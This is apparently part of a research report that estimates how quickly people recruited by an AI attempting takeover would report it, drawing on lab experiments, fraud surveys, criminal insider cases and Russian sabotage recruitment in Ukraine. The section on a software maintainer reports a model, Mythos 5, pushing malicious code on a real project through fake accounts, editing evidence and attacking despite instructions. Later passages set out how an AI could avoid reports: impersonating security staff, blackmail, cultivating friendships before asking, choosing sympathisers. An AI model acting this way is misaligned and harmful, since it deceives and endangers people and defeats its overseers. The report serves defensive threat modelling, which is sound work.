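A lie about a die roll in these experiments was worth a few cents. If an AI asked someone to disable a safety system or receive a dangerous pathogen, that person would have much better reasons to refuse and call the police. But an organiser who needed one particular technician could also offer a year's salary, and the technician might face prison for having helped even once. We can't tell from experiments with a 60-cent bonus which of these effects would be stronger.

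Milgram's experiments came closest to testing whether people would help cause grave harm, and the results give reason not to assume that people refuse once a request becomes serious enough. But his volunteers had reasons to trust the situation: they were at a university, a scientist was taking responsibility, and they could assume he would not let anyone die. A stranger offering cash for access to a server cabinet would give people none of these reasons. Researchers could not ethically test how people respond to more serious requests by convincing volunteers that they were helping to kill people.

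Laboratory participants also decided faster, generally within minutes, while the technician in the invented timeline thought it over for twelve days. In that time a recruit can consult a partner and find the courage to report, or get used to the idea and spend the advance. A forty-minute experiment cannot show which is more common, so defenders can hardly use it to estimate t.

### A software maintainer who said no

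In one recent case outside the laboratory, an AI made the request to a real person. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI (2026) says that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and used fake accounts to press a maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer fits the definition of a recruit because the model needed a human approval that it could not give itself.

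The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment made for suspicious files. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Maintainers of public software regularly look at strangers' code and have good reason to distrust it, but most people an AI might approach have had no such practice.

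AISI's own security monitoring, rather than the maintainer's refusal, alerted it on the morning of 28 July by flagging data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so it had gone unnoticed by AISI for up to three days. Staff began examining the model's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour. They could act this fast because AISI controlled the machines. If the first sign had been a complaint from the maintainer, somebody would have had to trace a few false accounts to a government laboratory before anyone could switch the model off.

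AISI says that when someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes it telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." In a takeover attempt, a recruit who confronts the requester would also give it a chance to alter the evidence. Investigators would have more evidence if the recruit saved copies of the messages and reported them before replying.

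A protest might not stop the model either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation and added up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all sixteen, Mythos 5 continued in every run, although when asked separately, it usually said that continuing would harm a real person. When the researchers also told it not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

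These results concern a model trying to finish a difficult exercise, and nothing suggests that it wanted power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That figure doesn't measure how often people resisted the model. The incident's only evidence about how recruits respond is one refusal, by someone whose job includes refusing.

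### Why some recruits would never report

Pay gives recruits a simple motive to stay silent. In an experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2015), insiders who lost out through someone's misconduct were more likely to report it than insiders who profited or were unaffected. A paid recruit resembles the insiders who profited, at least until he understands that a takeover would harm him too. An AI could delay this by keeping the harm distant or describing it as somebody else's loss. Insiders who lost out were also more likely to report when the misconduct hurt the authority that would punish it. This is some reason to expect that a technician would tell the company whose servers are at risk before telling an agency with nothing at stake.

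Fear mostly affects people who have already helped, who may expect prosecution, retaliation at work or blackmail. Pay and fear therefore mainly reduce the chance that someone reports after complying. People who refused at the outset have earned nothing and usually have little to confess, so if few of them report, the explanation must be different. Often it may be indifference, or the feeling that saying no was enough.

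Loyalty can keep both groups quiet. Waytz (2013) reports five studies linking the decision to report wrongdoing to a trade-off between fairness and loyalty. In Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), people wrote about real incidents they had witnessed, and those who had reported them cited fairness more, while those who had stayed silent cited loyalty more. Encouraging people to value fairness over loyalty also made them say they were more willing to report, though the Dutch predictions are a reason not to take such statements at face value.

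In these studies the loyalty was to other people, but users can become attached to an AI too. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it within days. Someone who has confided in an AI for a year might see reporting it as a betrayal, particularly if they expect the developer to delete or retrain it. They might refuse the request, assume the AI had made a mistake, and never mention it again.

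Bergemann argues that people are less likely to report a wrongdoer from their own group when the group is closely knit. An AI could therefore discourage reports by building a team whose members like one another and would not want to get each other arrested. But recruits who meet can also see each other refuse, which had the largest effect in Palermo. Keeping recruits apart would avoid that risk, but they would not develop the same loyalty.

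Some recruits might agree with the plan. A person who thinks that governments are leading the world to disaster could welcome an AI that promises to take over from them, and an AI could tailor its account of the plan to what each listener already believes. Money and immunity would do little to persuade such a person to come forward. Klaus Fuchs spied out of conviction, and recruiters for a cause generally look for people like him. If an AI could identify enough sympathisers before asking anyone for help, r, a and b would all be close to zero among the people it approached, regardless of their values among students.

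## Reports by employees and insiders, and how long they take

The students in the laboratory had minutes to decide, but employees who notice something wrong at work can take months. Fraud investigators' records give some idea of how long a scheme lasts among colleagues who might report it. Most of these schemes involve theft or bribery by staff. They differ greatly from a takeover attempt in motive and scale, but they also depend on keeping a secret inside an organisation.

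### How long a detected fraud lasts

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey of its members, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, and internal audit, the next most common route, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, both overall and among those exposed by a tip.

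The percentages are shares of detected frauds, not the chance that a fraud is detected. Suppose 100 frauds take place and ten are detected, four of them through tips. Tips then account for 40% of detected frauds, but a fraud had only a 4% chance of being exposed by a tip.

ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and counted only completed investigations with an identified culprit. Asking for the largest case probably makes the durations longer than they would be in a random sample, because losses grow with time. A fraud that a colleague reports in its first week is unlikely to be an investigator's largest case.

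The 12 months run from the start of the fraud to its detection, so they also don't measure how long witnesses hesitated. A bookkeeper who tipped off the company in month twelve may have noticed the false invoices only the day before. Some of the delay may also come from the accounting calendar. Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) points out that some schemes run over a financial year and are discovered when someone reviews the quarterly reports. An AI's plan would not have to follow that calendar and might be finished before the quarter ends.

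### More participants, but no earlier detection

The fraud cases do not show the pattern implied by Grimes's assumption that each participant is equally likely to talk. Under that assumption, three participants should produce a leak about three times as quickly as one.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
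| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

A lone fraudster has no accomplice to betray him, so his 12 months reflect only the risk that auditors, colleagues or customers will notice the fraud, or that he will give himself away. Accomplices should add to that risk, but either they add very little or they offset it by helping to hide the fraud. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily. The numbers may also be too coarse to show a small difference, because so many categories in the survey have a median of exactly 12 months that investigators were probably rounding to a year.

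Confessions exposed only about 1% of the frauds, after a median of 14 months. Some of the employees who sent tips may have taken part themselves, so the 1% may undercount participants who came forward. Even so, these figures give little reason to expect people who are already involved to speak up early.

The seniority of the people involved made more difference to how long a fraud lasted than their number did. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. An AI that recruited an executive might therefore go undetected for longer than one that recruited a technician, since fewer colleagues can question what an executive does.

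Organisations with a hotline detected frauds after a median of 12 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. (Another comparison in the same survey, for formal reporting mechanisms, found 11 months against 17.) Hotlines may not have caused all of the five-month difference, because 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had one, compared with 24% of smaller organisations, and the larger ones were also far more likely to have internal auditors and to monitor their data. Surprise audits were associated with a bigger difference, 8 months against 16. Even if hotlines caused the whole improvement, a plan lasting six weeks would have finished long before the 12-month median.

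Many employees don't use the hotline. Among those who reported outside the formal channels, the largest group, 32%, went first to their direct supervisor. A supervisor can usually pass a warning on but may not have the authority to shut anything down, so most of the delay in handling the report comes after the employee has made it.

### The frauds that nobody finds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who first prompted the exposure. Excluding cases exposed by the company's own management or board, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, 7%.

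The researchers did not credit insiders who spoke after a scandal had begun to come out. For the collapse of the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. This method suits the question of warning, because defenders gain most from whoever speaks first. It may also undercount employees, since a case in which an employee secretly tipped off a reporter would be credited to the media.

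Dyck and colleagues also think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If so, several people have kept quiet about nearly every fraud that stays hidden. Coady objected to estimates based on exposed conspiracies because nobody can list the hidden ones. For corporate fraud, however, the collapse of an accounting firm let researchers estimate how many frauds stay hidden.

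The firm was Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and about a fifth of large American public companies. After Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and investors were looking too. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

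Their method needs two assumptions: that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of it among Andersen's former clients. The normal chance of detection, D, is then

D = (share of other companies caught) / (share of former Andersen clients caught)

For example, if investigators had caught 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of the others, D would be one third. The actual ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 across four measures of misconduct. The paper's best estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two thirds of corporate fraud normally goes undetected.

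The first assumption holds up fairly well. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct. In 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups' detection rates no longer differed significantly. The second assumption is surely too strong, but if some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden, the true chance of detection is even lower than one third. The best estimate rests on two measures. One had only 21 cases, and the other counted corrected accounts, though not every false account is a deliberate fraud.

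These were large public companies monitored by auditors, regulators and investors, and some investors stood to profit from exposing a fraud. An AI's recruits might be doing odd jobs for a new company that nobody monitors. But employees may be more willing to report a threat to their own safety than to report accounting fraud.

### What happens to people who speak up

Surveys of employees suggest higher rates of reporting. In 2024 the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, surveyed about 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Roughly a quarter had been aware of misconduct at work during the previous year, and about two thirds of those said they had raised it. Nearly half of those who raised it said they had suffered retaliation.

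Two thirds is seven times the share of students who reported in the Dutch experiment. Part of the gap may come from respondents overstating their willingness to speak up, since those students' peers predicted their own behaviour so badly. The questions also differ, because raising a concern can mean telling a manager about someone's expenses, and a witness to misconduct hasn't necessarily been asked to take part.

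The people who exposed large corporate frauds fared worse. Dyck and colleagues found 27 cases in which an employee blew the whistle, and in 37% of them the employee stayed anonymous. Among those whose names came out, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many said they wouldn't do it again. The researchers found no sign that the whistleblower protections Congress introduced in 2002 led more employees to come forward, which is a reason for caution when designing similar protections for staff at AI companies.

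Money seems to have worked better. An American law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. The rewards can be very large (three of the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million), but they took five to ten years to arrive. A reward can persuade people to report fraud, but it doesn't necessarily make them report it quickly.

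Most of these employees were accusing their own bosses. A technician who reports a bribe from a stranger accuses nobody at the company, which will probably be grateful, so the retaliation figures overstate the risk to such a person. The figures may be a better guide when the suspect is the AI that the employer sells. If an employee of an AI developer reported that its main product had tried to recruit him, the report could cost the company a great deal of money.

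### Three approaches by criminals

In three recent cases, criminals outside a company offered money to an insider who didn't know them, in exchange for access or data. This makes the cases more like the invented data centre case than accounting fraud is.

According to the American criminal complaint, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov messaged an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory on 16 July 2020. He flew to the United States and on 3 August asked the employee to help put malicious software on Tesla's network, so that his group could steal data and demand a ransom. He offered $500,000 and later $1 million. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and by 7 August agents were recording the two men's conversations. The employee kept meeting Kriuchkov for another two weeks. On 21 August Kriuchkov said his group had postponed the job, and the FBI arrested him the next day.

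The FBI was acting by day 22, counting from the first message, so t + h was at most 22 days. The malware was still not on the network on day 36, so T was more than 36 days. The warning W was therefore more than 14 days, and it could have been much longer, because the plan depended on an employee who was by then working with the FBI.

The BBC's cybersecurity correspondent, Joe Tidy, described an attempt to recruit him in an article in September 2025. In July, someone claiming to speak for the ransomware group Medusa had contacted him on Signal and offered him 15% of any ransom, later raised to 25%, for access through his laptop. Tidy took advice from a senior editor and kept the conversation going. After three days, on a Sunday evening, he decided to consult the BBC's information security team the next morning. The criminals gave him until midnight on Monday but lost patience before then and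 flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one. He called the security team, which cut him off from the BBC's systems.

Tidy's editor knew within three days, but the people who could disconnect his account found out only when the attack had started. If the criminals had kept to their deadline, talking to those people on Monday morning would have left most of a day to act. The criminals attacked early, so the warning was zero or slightly negative. The attack failed because Tidy didn't tap "accept". In the formula, t was very short and h made up nearly all of the delay. However, a newsroom has its own reasons to let a conversation with criminals continue, and few recruits would be investigating the recruiter for a story.

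Criminals succeeded in bribing customer support workers for Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' personal details. The workers were outside the United States, and some were employed by a contractor. Coinbase told the attorney general of Maine that the breach affected 69,461 people, began on 26 December 2024 and was discovered on 11 May 2025. The company received an email demanding $20 million the same day it discovered the breach.

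No recruit is known to have reported the bribes. Nobody can take back copied data, so the first theft can be treated as the point of no return. If Coinbase understood what was happening 136 days later, the warning time was −136 days, not counting any handling delay. The company had seen parts of the scheme earlier. Its security monitoring had caught some workers opening records without a business reason, and Coinbase had dismissed them. Reuters reported that Coinbase knew by January, between 6 and 36 days after the breach began, that a contractor's employee in India had been photographing her screen. Coinbase concluded that the separate incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the email.

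| Case | First approach | First report by a recruit | Defenders act or discover | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 16 July 2020, with the offer on 3 August | 3–7 August | By 7 August | More than 14 days |
| BBC | July 2025 (day 0) | Day 0–3, to an editor | About day 3, during the attack | Zero or slightly negative |
| Coinbase | By 26 December 2024 | None known | 11 May 2025 | −136 days |

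### Before and after saying yes

A person who reports a criminal proposal risks little if they have only heard it, but once they have helped, reporting it means confessing to a crime. If that risk deters people, reports should come soon after someone is approached or not at all.

The three cases fit this account. The Tesla employee reported the offer within four days, and Tidy told an editor within three days of the first message. The support workers who took bribes apparently told nobody in more than four months. The size of the offer doesn't explain the difference, because the Tesla employee turned down a million dollars.

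But the way each case became public weakens the test. The Tesla and BBC cases are known because the person approached reported it, and the Coinbase case because the theft worked. Someone who turned down a bribe and said nothing would appear in neither group. The criminals may well have approached other Coinbase support workers who refused, but no such refusal is known to have stopped the scheme. Tidy's contact claimed that insiders at two other organisations had already made deals with the group. This may have been a sales pitch, but it is also what we would expect if most successful recruitment stays hidden.

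The fraud data include people who were already involved, so they partly test the idea that implicated people seldom come forward. Confessions were rare and late, which supports it. But Dyck and colleagues found that a wish to avoid legal liability seemed relevant in 35% of the cases with a named whistleblower, so involvement can also push people to talk. It probably does so mostly when they think the scheme is about to fail, because only then does confessing first look safer than silence. A recruit who expected the AI to win would not have this reason to confess.

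The Tesla case also shows how a recruiter can delay giving someone anything to report. Kriuchkov spent 18 days on friendly messages and a holiday trip before he mentioned the malware, and until then the employee could report little except that an acquaintance was being generous. An AI could easily keep up that kind of friendship with thousands of people and make its request only when it was nearly ready to act. They would have little to report before the request, and a report four days after it might come too late.

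### A plan that lasts weeks

A 12-month median means that half of detected frauds last longer than a year. If the chance of detection were the same every day, the share of eventually detected frauds that came to light within 30 days would be

1 − (1/2)^(30/365) ≈ 5.5%

ACFE found that a third of frauds came to light within six months, which implies a similar chance of detection within 30 days, about 6.4%. These percentages cover only frauds that are eventually detected. If only a third of frauds ever are, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, the chance that a fraud comes to light within 30 days falls to about 1.8%. Employees' tips account for roughly 24% of detections, so the chance that an employee exposes a fraud in its first month is about 0.4%.

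The calculation mixes two populations, because the one-third estimate comes from large public companies and the durations come from organisations of every size. It also assumes that detection is equally likely every day, which is probably wrong. The 5.5% would be too high if a fraud leaves few traces in its first month, but the bias towards large cases would make it too low. Even if the final figure were ten times too small, a month-long plan would escape employees' reports about 96% of the time.

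This applies to schemes that colleagues have to notice for themselves, and most of what recruits do for their employer, wittingly or not, would look like ordinary work for at least a few weeks. A direct approach is different because the person approached knows about it at once. The technician in the invented timeline took 12 days to speak up, longer than the Tesla employee or the BBC reporter. Against a plan that lasts weeks, defenders would have to rely mainly on people like these, who report a suspicious request before agreeing to anything. The three cases suggest that such people can report within days, but they don't show how many of those approached would do so.

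## Strangers recruited online for sabotage in Ukraine

The Tesla, BBC and Coinbase cases are individual incidents, and nobody knows how many similar approaches were never reported. More cases have been recorded in Ukraine, where Russian intelligence services have systematically recruited Ukrainians online since early 2024 to photograph military sites, burn vehicles and carry bombs. The Ukrainian authorities ask the public to report every approach and have published counts of reports, arrests and attacks.

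### A recruiter whom nobody meets

Russian handlers usually find people on Telegram, a messaging app, in channels where users look for work, quick money or drugs. Vasyl Bohdan, head of Ukraine's juvenile police, says in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them* that a handler first befriends the recruit, then pays for a minor task, such as photographing a building or painting graffiti, and only later asks for arson or the delivery of a parcel. The recruit normally never meets the handler. An AI could do nearly all of the handler's job, which consists of sending messages, making payments and tracking a phone's location.

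Handlers treat recruits as expendable. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* describes a woman in Mykolaiv who thought she was delivering money in February 2025. Her handlers set off the bomb in her bag by remote control, killing her and three soldiers. On 11 March they did the same to two teenagers near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk, killing one and badly injuring the other. The boys had built the bomb but did not expect it to kill them. Dead recruits can't confess or sell their stories later, so investigators lose some late leaks that might have helped them.

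The recruiters approach people much as an AI might, but the setting is different. Ukrainians are at war with the recruiters' country and have seen the warnings on television and in school, so they are probably more likely to report than people who have never heard of an AI recruiting anyone. But handlers can pick people who are unlikely to report. In LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU, or SSU in its English publications), says that Russian agencies look for people with addictions, minors and the elderly. An AI that needed one particular data centre technician would have much less choice.

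### Eighteen thousand reports

In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched a Telegram chatbot for reporting recruitment attempts, called "Burn the FSB-man" (the FSB is Russia's Federal Security Service). It asks for the handler's nickname or phone number, the app where the conversation took place and the proposed target, according to the SBU's *SSU calls on Ukrainians to report attempts of recruitment*. The SBU promises confidentiality.

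More than 500 reports arrived within about a week, according to dev.ua's *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days* (the "fifty" in its headline is a mistake). The total had passed 5,000 by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and it had passed 18,000 by February 2026. After the first rush, people therefore sent about 1,000 reports a month until April 2025 and about 1,300 a month after that.

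When the chatbot had received 5,000 reports, Semykina also said that the authorities had detained more than 600 people over the previous 18 months. The chatbot had existed for less than five of those months. If detentions ran at an even pace, about 150 happened in that time, so there were more than 30 reports for each detention.

Neither ratio shows what share of the people approached reported the approach. Several people may have reported the same handler, and some may have reported an advertisement that nobody sent them personally. The detained are people who agreed to help and got caught. Neither total includes people who helped without being detected or people who refused an approach without reporting it.

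The reporting rate is unknown because nobody outside the Russian services knows how many people Russian handlers approached. If they approached 100,000 people while the chatbot collected its 18,000 reports, at most 18% reported, and if they approached a million, at most 1.8% did. It is also unclear what should count as an approach. The Kyiv Independent notes that a single Telegram group can have 200,000 members, so one advertisement for "easy work" could reach more people than have ever used the chatbot.

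### Children who went to the police

The police keep a separate count of children who report recruitment attempts to them. Bohdan gave the first figure on 22 May 2025, according to Barsukova's *Almost 50 children in Ukraine have reported attempted recruitment by Russia* (2025). That figure covered the period since the police had begun asking children to come forward, according to ZMINA's *Almost 50 children told police about attempted recruitment* (2025). The later figures come from Bohdan and Andrii Niebytov, deputy head of the National Police.

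| Date of the count | Reports | Who reported |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Almost 50 | Children |
| 4 July 2025 | Almost 70 | Children |
| Shortly before the 2025 school year | 74 | Young people |
| Early 2026 | More than 130 | Children and their parents |
| August 2026 | 260 | Children |

The last figure may be wrong. *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel* (Kravchenko, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, says that 260 children contacted the authorities of their own accord. But Ukrinform's *Russian special services draw 260 Ukrainian children into criminal activities* quotes a deputy prosecutor general who gives the same number for children who had taken part in such crimes. The match could be a coincidence, or somebody could have confused the two groups. If the police figure is wrong, the latest reliable count is the 130 from early 2026.

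*Police Disclosed Number of Russian-Directed Terror Attacks Involving Recruited Ukrainian Children* (Kohanets and Frolova, 2025) gives police figures for both sabotage and reporting on one date, in early July 2025. Bohdan said that 62 children had taken part in 65 acts of sabotage since January, and almost 70 had come forward. Among the children the police knew about, then, slightly more had reported than had carried out an attack. This is more hopeful than the Dutch experiment, where eight students complied for each one who reported. But the comparison leaves out children who refused without telling anyone, and those who used the chatbot instead of going to the police.

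### Attacks carried out and attacks prevented

Recruitment for serious violence grew quickly, according to police figures. Kravchenko reports nine terrorist attacks by recruited Ukrainians in 2024 and 61 in 2025, 27 of which the police stopped during preparation. For 2026, the police had registered 31 attacks and prevented another 14. These 2026 figures can be dated to August from Euromaidan Press' *From "easy money" to murder* (2026), which retells the same police statement.

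Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors* also gives 61 cases and 27 prevented for 2025, but treats the 27 as additional to the 61 rather than part of them. The choice of count affects whether prevention appears to have got worse.

| Period and reading | Attacks not prevented | Prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, if the 27 are among the 61 | 34 | 27 | 44% |
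| 2025, if the 27 are additional | 61 | 27 | 31% |
| 2026 to August | 31 | 14 | 31% |

The police stopped a smaller share of attacks in 2026 than in 2025 on the first reading, and the same share in both years on the second. Either way, more than half of the attacks went ahead, even though almost everyone in Ukraine had heard about the recruiters.

The Security Service of Ukraine's (SBU) *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* (2026) reports that the SBU has recorded more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, and that it and the police solved 249 of them and prevented 84. Because this total includes sabotage as well as terrorism, it probably contains most or all of the attacks in the police figures, and adding the two together would count some attacks twice. The SBU does not explain whether the 84 are part of the 300, or whether a prevented attack also counts as solved.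 If the 84 are part of the total, the authorities prevented at most 28% of the acts. If they are additional, the share is about 22%.

Both are far below the 80% that Semykina claimed in LB.ua's *Russia recruits elderly people for sabotage in Ukraine* (2026). She may have been using a broader definition of prevention. She may also have been thinking of solved cases, since 249 of about 300 cases were solved (83%) and the police say they solved 80% of the attacks registered in 2026. Catching an arsonist after a fire can prevent later fires, but it doesn't count as a warning of that fire.

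### What stopped the attacks

The published totals don't distinguish between attacks the authorities stopped because a recruit reported them and attacks they discovered in some other way. Semykina says SBU officers process the chatbot's reports together with the agency's own intelligence, so even the officers involved might find it hard to tell which source helped them stop an attack.

The clearest case of a report stopping an attack involves a 15-year-old schoolgirl in Ivano-Frankivsk. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police prevent terrorist attack in downtown Ivano-Frankivsk*, a handler offered her money to build a bomb in a rented flat and carry it to the city's central park at rush hour, where he planned to detonate it while she was beside it. After she reported this to the chatbot, officers stayed with her and documented the plot, much as the FBI had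 done with the Tesla employee.

The SBU gives no dates for her first message, her report or the planned explosion, so we can't calculate the warning W in days. W was certainly positive, because officers had time to follow the preparations. If she reported soon after the first offer, they had at least the time it takes to rent a flat and build a device.

Other cases have the same gap. Semykina describes a student in the Ternopil region who was targeted for recruitment and went to a juvenile police officer a few days after a talk at school. The student's report prevented a crime and identified the handler, but the few days are counted from the talk, not from the approach. A 16-year-old in Synelnykove, near the front line, was offered a job burning mobile phone masts and a military depot. He contacted the authorities immediately, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National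 Police award another four teenagers for thwarting FSB's attempts*. "Immediately" suggests a small t, but T is unknown, and his handler could have offered the same job to someone else. A report like his stops an attack only if it leads the police to the handler or the next recruit, or gets somebody to guard the masts.

In several other cases, the authorities learned of the plan without a report from the person carrying it out:

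- In Chernihiv, a 15-year-old girl carried a parcel to a police station for a promised fee of up to $2,000. Kulakova, in *Russian Intelligence Tried to Use 15-Year-Old Ukrainian Girl as Suicide Bomber*, explains that the police had already arrested an 18-year-old for setting fire to a government office. He agreed to cooperate, the handlers told him to build the bomb, and officers replaced it with a harmless copy.
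- In Kyiv, a 17-year-old under house arrest for burning soldiers' cars wrote to his handler to offer his services again. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU prevents another terrorist attack in Kyiv* credits an interception.
- In Ternopil, officers found and disarmed a bomb that a 14-year-old girl had left beside a police building. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police detain 14-year-old enemy agent* mentions no report from her or anyone else.

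The Chernihiv girl told only her handlers that she didn't want to travel so far. They answered that she had already agreed, and she went. The warning came from another recruit, whom the handlers used again after his arrest. He had committed the arson in November 2024 and the bomb plot followed before the end of the year, so his cooperation gave the authorities at most two months' notice. An AI that used each recruit for only one task would face less of this risk, but it would have to find new people more often.

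### When the recruiter claims to be the authorities

Handlers can stop people from reporting them, without relying on loyalty or money, by pretending to be the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU). The agency's *SSU warns* (2026) describes callers who take personal details from the customer databases of online shops and accuse people of made-up offences, such as buying medicine from Russian websites. They send a forged summons for questioning with the signature of a senior SBU official, then offer to have the case dropped if the person follows a soldier, sets fire to a vehicle or delivers a parcel. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainians think their own security service is calling* (2026) reports that the SBU and the police uncovered dozens of these attempts in the first half of 2026, and that the tactic is several years old.

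With older people, the callers often appeal to patriotism instead of fear. They say a certain soldier is secretly working for the enemy and ask for help tracking him or placing a package under his car at five in the morning. Semykina says that people over 70, who grew up in the Soviet Union, tend to trust anyone who claims to be from the security services. When officers detained one retired serviceman, he could not believe that he hadn't been working for his own country.

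A recruit who thinks the authorities ordered the task may know it is violent and still see nothing to report. One who believes he is under investigation has reason to avoid the SBU, because he thinks its officers are the people threatening him. In both cases the chance of a report is close to zero, even if the handler never asks for secrecy.

Russian services also imitate the channels people use to report. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) warns in *SSU warns how to avoid fake pages of Burn the FSB-man chatbot* that they have made copies of the chatbot with addresses that differ by a letter or an underscore. A person who uses a copy thinks he has reported and has no reason to do so again, but the SBU does not receive his message, so it never sets t in the detection window. Whoever runs the copy could also learn which recruits have turned against the plan. The imitation has since spread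 to official pages in general. Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait* that Russian intelligence uses fake government pages to spread disinformation and collect data on their subscribers.

An AI could easily copy these methods. It could pose as the company's security team in a message to a technician, say the device in the server cabinet is part of a secret audit, and ask him not to discuss it with colleagues. If he rang a number in the message to check, the AI could answer. To counter such deception, the SBU tells people that it never assigns tasks or sends official documents through messaging apps. A company could announce a similarly simple rule and tell staff to check unusual requests through a contact they already have.

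### Blackmail and the way back

Once a recruit has done one task, handlers can use it to blackmail them. The Kyiv Independent reports that handlers threaten to expose hesitant teenagers as collaborators, using photographs or graffiti the handlers paid for earlier. The threat is serious because adults who agree to help a foreign intelligence service face up to 15 years or life in prison, according to Semykina, and criminal responsibility for sabotage and terrorism starts at 14.

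A person who has done nothing wrong can also be blackmailed. The 14-year-old in Ternopil first refused, according to New Lines Magazine. Russian agents then hacked her phone and threatened to publish intimate photographs of her, and she built the bomb. Her case is an exception to the idea that someone who has only heard a criminal proposal can report it at little risk. It also shows that a refusal may not last. Defenders who counted her as having refused would have been wrong within days or weeks. An AI with access to a person's private messages could make the same threat.

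A handler has much less power over a recruit who reports early. When the schoolgirl in Ivano-Frankivsk refused to take the bomb to the city centre, her handler threatened to turn her in to the SBU. The threat was empty because the SBU was already working with her, but it would have frightened a girl who had built the same bomb and told nobody.

The Ukrainian authorities try to give people in that position a way to back out. In Ukrinform's *No jail for child saboteurs, but parents liable*, Bohdan says that courts treat it as mitigating if a child stops before completing the crime and goes to the police, though this falls well short of immunity. The campaign also includes a film about the inevitability of punishment, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *Burn the FSB-man*. The film may deter people who haven't yet agreed, but it could also convince someone who has already taken the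 first payment that confessing is pointless. Immunity for people who come forward late would lessen that risk but weaken deterrence somewhat.

### Did publicity raise reporting?

Officials say the campaign works. Bohdan told The Kyiv Independent in the summer of 2025 that successful recruitment of children had fallen "exponentially" over the previous year as more of them reported approaches. Weeks earlier, he had told Ukrinform that the decline was slight but steady.

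The campaign probably produced reports that nobody would otherwise have sent. The chatbot gave people an obvious place to write, and 500 reports in a week would be hard to explain without it. The Ternopil student who went to the police days after a talk is also good evidence, though only of one case. It is much less clear that people became more willing to report. The number of children who came forward grew between 2025 and 2026, but that may be because Russian services approached more children. Chatbot reports rose by less than a third between the two periods, even though the campaign had added billboards, television and lessons across the country.

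The arrests also don't show a clear fall in child recruitment. Minors made up about a quarter of the people the SBU had arrested by June 2025. In December, The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025) put them at more than a quarter of arrests since 2024. ZMINA's *Forty-four cases of child recruitment by Russian special services* (2026) gives a rare year-by-year count for the Kharkiv region: 19 cases in 2024, 19 in 2025 and six by early July 2026. The first two figures show no decline during the period Bohdan was describing. The 2026 figure might be the start of a decline, but even if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce six or fewer cases in half a year about one time in six.

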